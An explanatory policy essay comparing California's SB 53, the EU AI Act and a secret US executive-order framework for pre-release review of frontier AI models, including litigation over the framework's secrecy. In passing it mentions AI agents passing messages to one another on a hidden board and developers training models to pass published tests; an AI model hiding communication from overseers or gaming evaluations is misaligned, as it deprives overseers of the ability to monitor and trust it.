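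OpenAI has been trying to spread such rules beyond California. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes a "reverse federalism" in which laws in California, New York and Illinois prepare the way for a national standard. A federal law could raise minimum requirements nationwide or replace state laws with something weaker. The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

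### A federal framework that nobody can read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

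Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the two sides, receive the model. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence to release models.

On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and the framework's legal basis.

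On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list the government supplied, which includes a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations. It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

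| Question | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The most capable, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on large developers | Those above a classified threshold |
| Who sets the safety standard? | The company, within the Code; the AI Office can demand more | The company | Unpublished |
| What does the government see? | Frameworks, reports and, on request, the model | The published framework and incident reports | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
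| What happens if the company does nothing? | Fines up to 3% of turnover | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | Officially, nothing |
| Who can change the arrangement? | EU lawmakers, the Code's drafters and the company, each for its own layer | The legislature, and the company for its framework | The president and the agencies |

That June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and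 that a president may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. It recommends that Congress grant that power openly and let courts review its use.

In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the left-leaning think tank, also asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, so if the American framework forbids that access, a developer could not comply with both. Neither the AI Office nor the public can check whether this conflict exists.

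The government has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them and foreign rivals could learn what American agencies can measure. The case for keeping the review procedure secret is much weaker, because publishing how long a review takes, who decides and whether a developer can appeal would reveal nothing about how to hack a power station.

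A secret rule may still give specific instructions to the people who have it. NSA officials may apply the same threshold every time, and developers may have received clear terms. Larkfield's testers know their limit. If it were secret, they could not tell whether nine break-ins called for more safeguards, and they would have to ask an official each time. The secret framework also does little to restrain officials, because no court, legislator or competitor can point to a sentence they have ignored. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret framework limits that discretion.

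### Who should choose the standard

SB 53 does fairly well by this comparison. Anyone can read OpenAI's framework, so critics were able to find the word "may" in it. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because the rule it accused OpenAI of breaking was public.

Another advantage of letting developers write the rules is that they know their models best and can change a safeguard in days. In August 2026, OpenAI rewrote its security rules for Astra within weeks of discovering what its agents could do. The EU took almost a year after passing the Act to finish the Code, and it was another year before anyone could enforce it. Legislators writing detailed safeguards in 2024 would probably not have anticipated agents that pass messages to one another on a hidden board. When developers write different frameworks, regulators can also compare approaches before imposing one on everyone.

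The disadvantage of these laws is that the company chooses the standard by which others will judge it, and they will find that choice hard to challenge because the company knows more than they do. If OpenAI uses tests it designed to decide that a model lacks long-range autonomy, an attorney general's office has few people who could show otherwise. National legislators who set the rules for their own pay and elections were in a similar position, but their voters could at least understand those rules.

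Weak self-written rules are a less serious problem where a regulator can demand better ones. In the EU, the general duty to reduce systemic risk gives the AI Office grounds to reject a framework that is too weak. The Office can also order its own evaluation of the model, and a panel of scientists advises it. The Office can therefore correct the rules a developer writes, if it is willing to use its powers. California's attorney general has no comparable power. The attorney general can enforce OpenAI's framework as written but can't require OpenAI to strengthen it by replacing "may" with "will".

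California could add a duty to keep the framework adequate, but a court would then have to decide what is adequate, and judges know less about AI models than the AI Office does. Another approach is to improve how the law is updated. LawAI, commenting on a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, recommended periodic reviews by a designated body with enough information and expertise to update the rules. It also advised lawmakers to use computing power as a first filter for which models to cover, combined with tests of what the models can do. SB 53 already requires the state's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

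California could make a smaller amendment requiring developers to give 21 days' public notice before a weaker rule takes effect. OpenAI's nonprofit must already give the attorney general the same notice before it changes its mission. At present, a developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and publish its reasons as late as 31 March. With the amendment, developers would still choose their own standards and could tighten them immediately. But disputes over a framework's wording could take place before a model's release, rather than starting afterward as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.
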